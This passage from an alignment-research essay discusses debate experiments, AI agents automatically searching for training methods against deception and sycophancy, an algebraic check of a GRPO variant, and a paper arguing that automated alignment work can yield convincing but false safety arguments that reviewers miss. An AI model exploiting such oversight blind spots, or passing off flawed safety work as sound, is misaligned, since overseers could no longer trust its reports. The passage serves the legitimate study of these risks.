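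Theorists can also arrange tests without waiting for developers. UK AISI wants experiments on debate, such as running prover-estimator debates with people or current models, and making small changes to outputs to see whether the conclusions are stable. It also wants a dataset that would show whether obfuscated arguments arise in practice. But it warns that oversight methods may work unusually well on tasks people can easily check, so success on those tasks could hide failures elsewhere. A successful experiment is therefore stronger evidence for a method if it tests an assumption that would still matter on harder tasks.

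### Automated search for training methods

AI agents can now propose and test training methods in large numbers, which may reduce the need to derive them by hand. DiscoPOP was an early example of a loss found by search. Chen and colleagues' experiment was much broader, covering ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception and sycophancy. Five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each kind in parallel, sharing a literature review and a ranking of their results. In total, they produced 1,601 methods. The best reduced the target behaviour on a test the agents had never seen and also worked on larger models.

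Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 researchers with experience in AI safety. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven problems for which the researchers had submitted one. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair. The researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results. The agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts, so it benefited from luck. But an agent cost about $4 an hour and a researcher $150, so the agents would be attractive even if their average idea were worse.

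The agents relied heavily on published work, and published derivations supplied some of their best material. On sycophancy, 98 percent of their methods built on an earlier technique by training the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. Removing the literature review from one sycophancy run lowered the final score from 29.4 to 20.7 percent of the possible improvement, although a single run is weak evidence. When Chen and colleagues accepted only methods that a model judged novel, the winning method did much better than the usual one in an independent audit for power seeking but worse in the audit for sycophancy.

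The agents' methods also became more complicated as a run went on. More complicated methods scored higher overall, mainly because later methods were both more complicated and better. Among methods from the same stage of a run, this correlation weakened or reversed. Search may therefore keep adding parts that do nothing, and a derivation could help identify which to remove.

A second experiment shows what algebra done by hand can still contribute. In *From AI Assistant to AI Scientist*, Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had agents based on Google's Gemini 3 Pro search for improvements to GRPO. They tested 64 algorithms, including GRPO itself, on a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained for mathematics. The best one raised the overall score from 47.8 to 52.5. More than two-thirds of the gain came from one 30-problem competition, where the model solved 13 problems instead of 8 when given 32 attempts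 at each. The search used the same overall score to choose among algorithms, so some of the gain is probably luck.

Xia and colleagues attribute part of the improvement to "analytic-variance scaling", which they describe as replacing the variance observed in a batch. Their formula takes the average of the squared rewards in a group and subtracts the square of the average reward:

(1/k) · Σ r_i² − ( average r )² = (1/k) · Σ ( r_i − average r )²

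The right-hand side is the variance that GRPO already uses. For rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, both sides equal 0.1875, and the square root is the 0.433 from the earlier GRPO example. The new version sets a minimum standard deviation, and it came with a stricter penalty for badly formatted answers and a change to another setting. The scaling is otherwise the same, so any real improvement over GRPO must come from these differences. Xia and colleagues say that the gain reflects several coordinated changes and that their explanations are hypotheses. An agent could also do this algebra, but a search that rewards only scores gives it little reason to.

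These experiments reduce the value of deriving small changes to a loss when a benchmark can quickly rank the alternatives. They matter less for problems without a benchmark. Chen and colleagues say that their agents have nothing to work towards when a failure is unknown or too rare to measure, and that their results may not extend to research that is hard to supervise. Guarantees for future systems mostly concern such problems.

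*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) explains why handing such research to agents could be dangerous even if the agents aren't trying to deceive anyone. Training pushes agents to produce work that people approve of, so the remaining errors tend to be those reviewers are least likely to notice. Developers could then accept a convincing but false argument that a system is safe. The paper lists choosing research directions among the tasks that are hard to supervise, so choosing problems may be harder to delegate safely than solving them.

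Proofs are a partial exception, because a computer can check every step, as one did for a version of Brown-Cohen and colleagues' debate theorem. But checking the proof doesn't show whether real arguments are stable or whether real judges make the kind of errors the theorem allows. People still have to decide which assumptions are worth proving things from and find out whether they are true.
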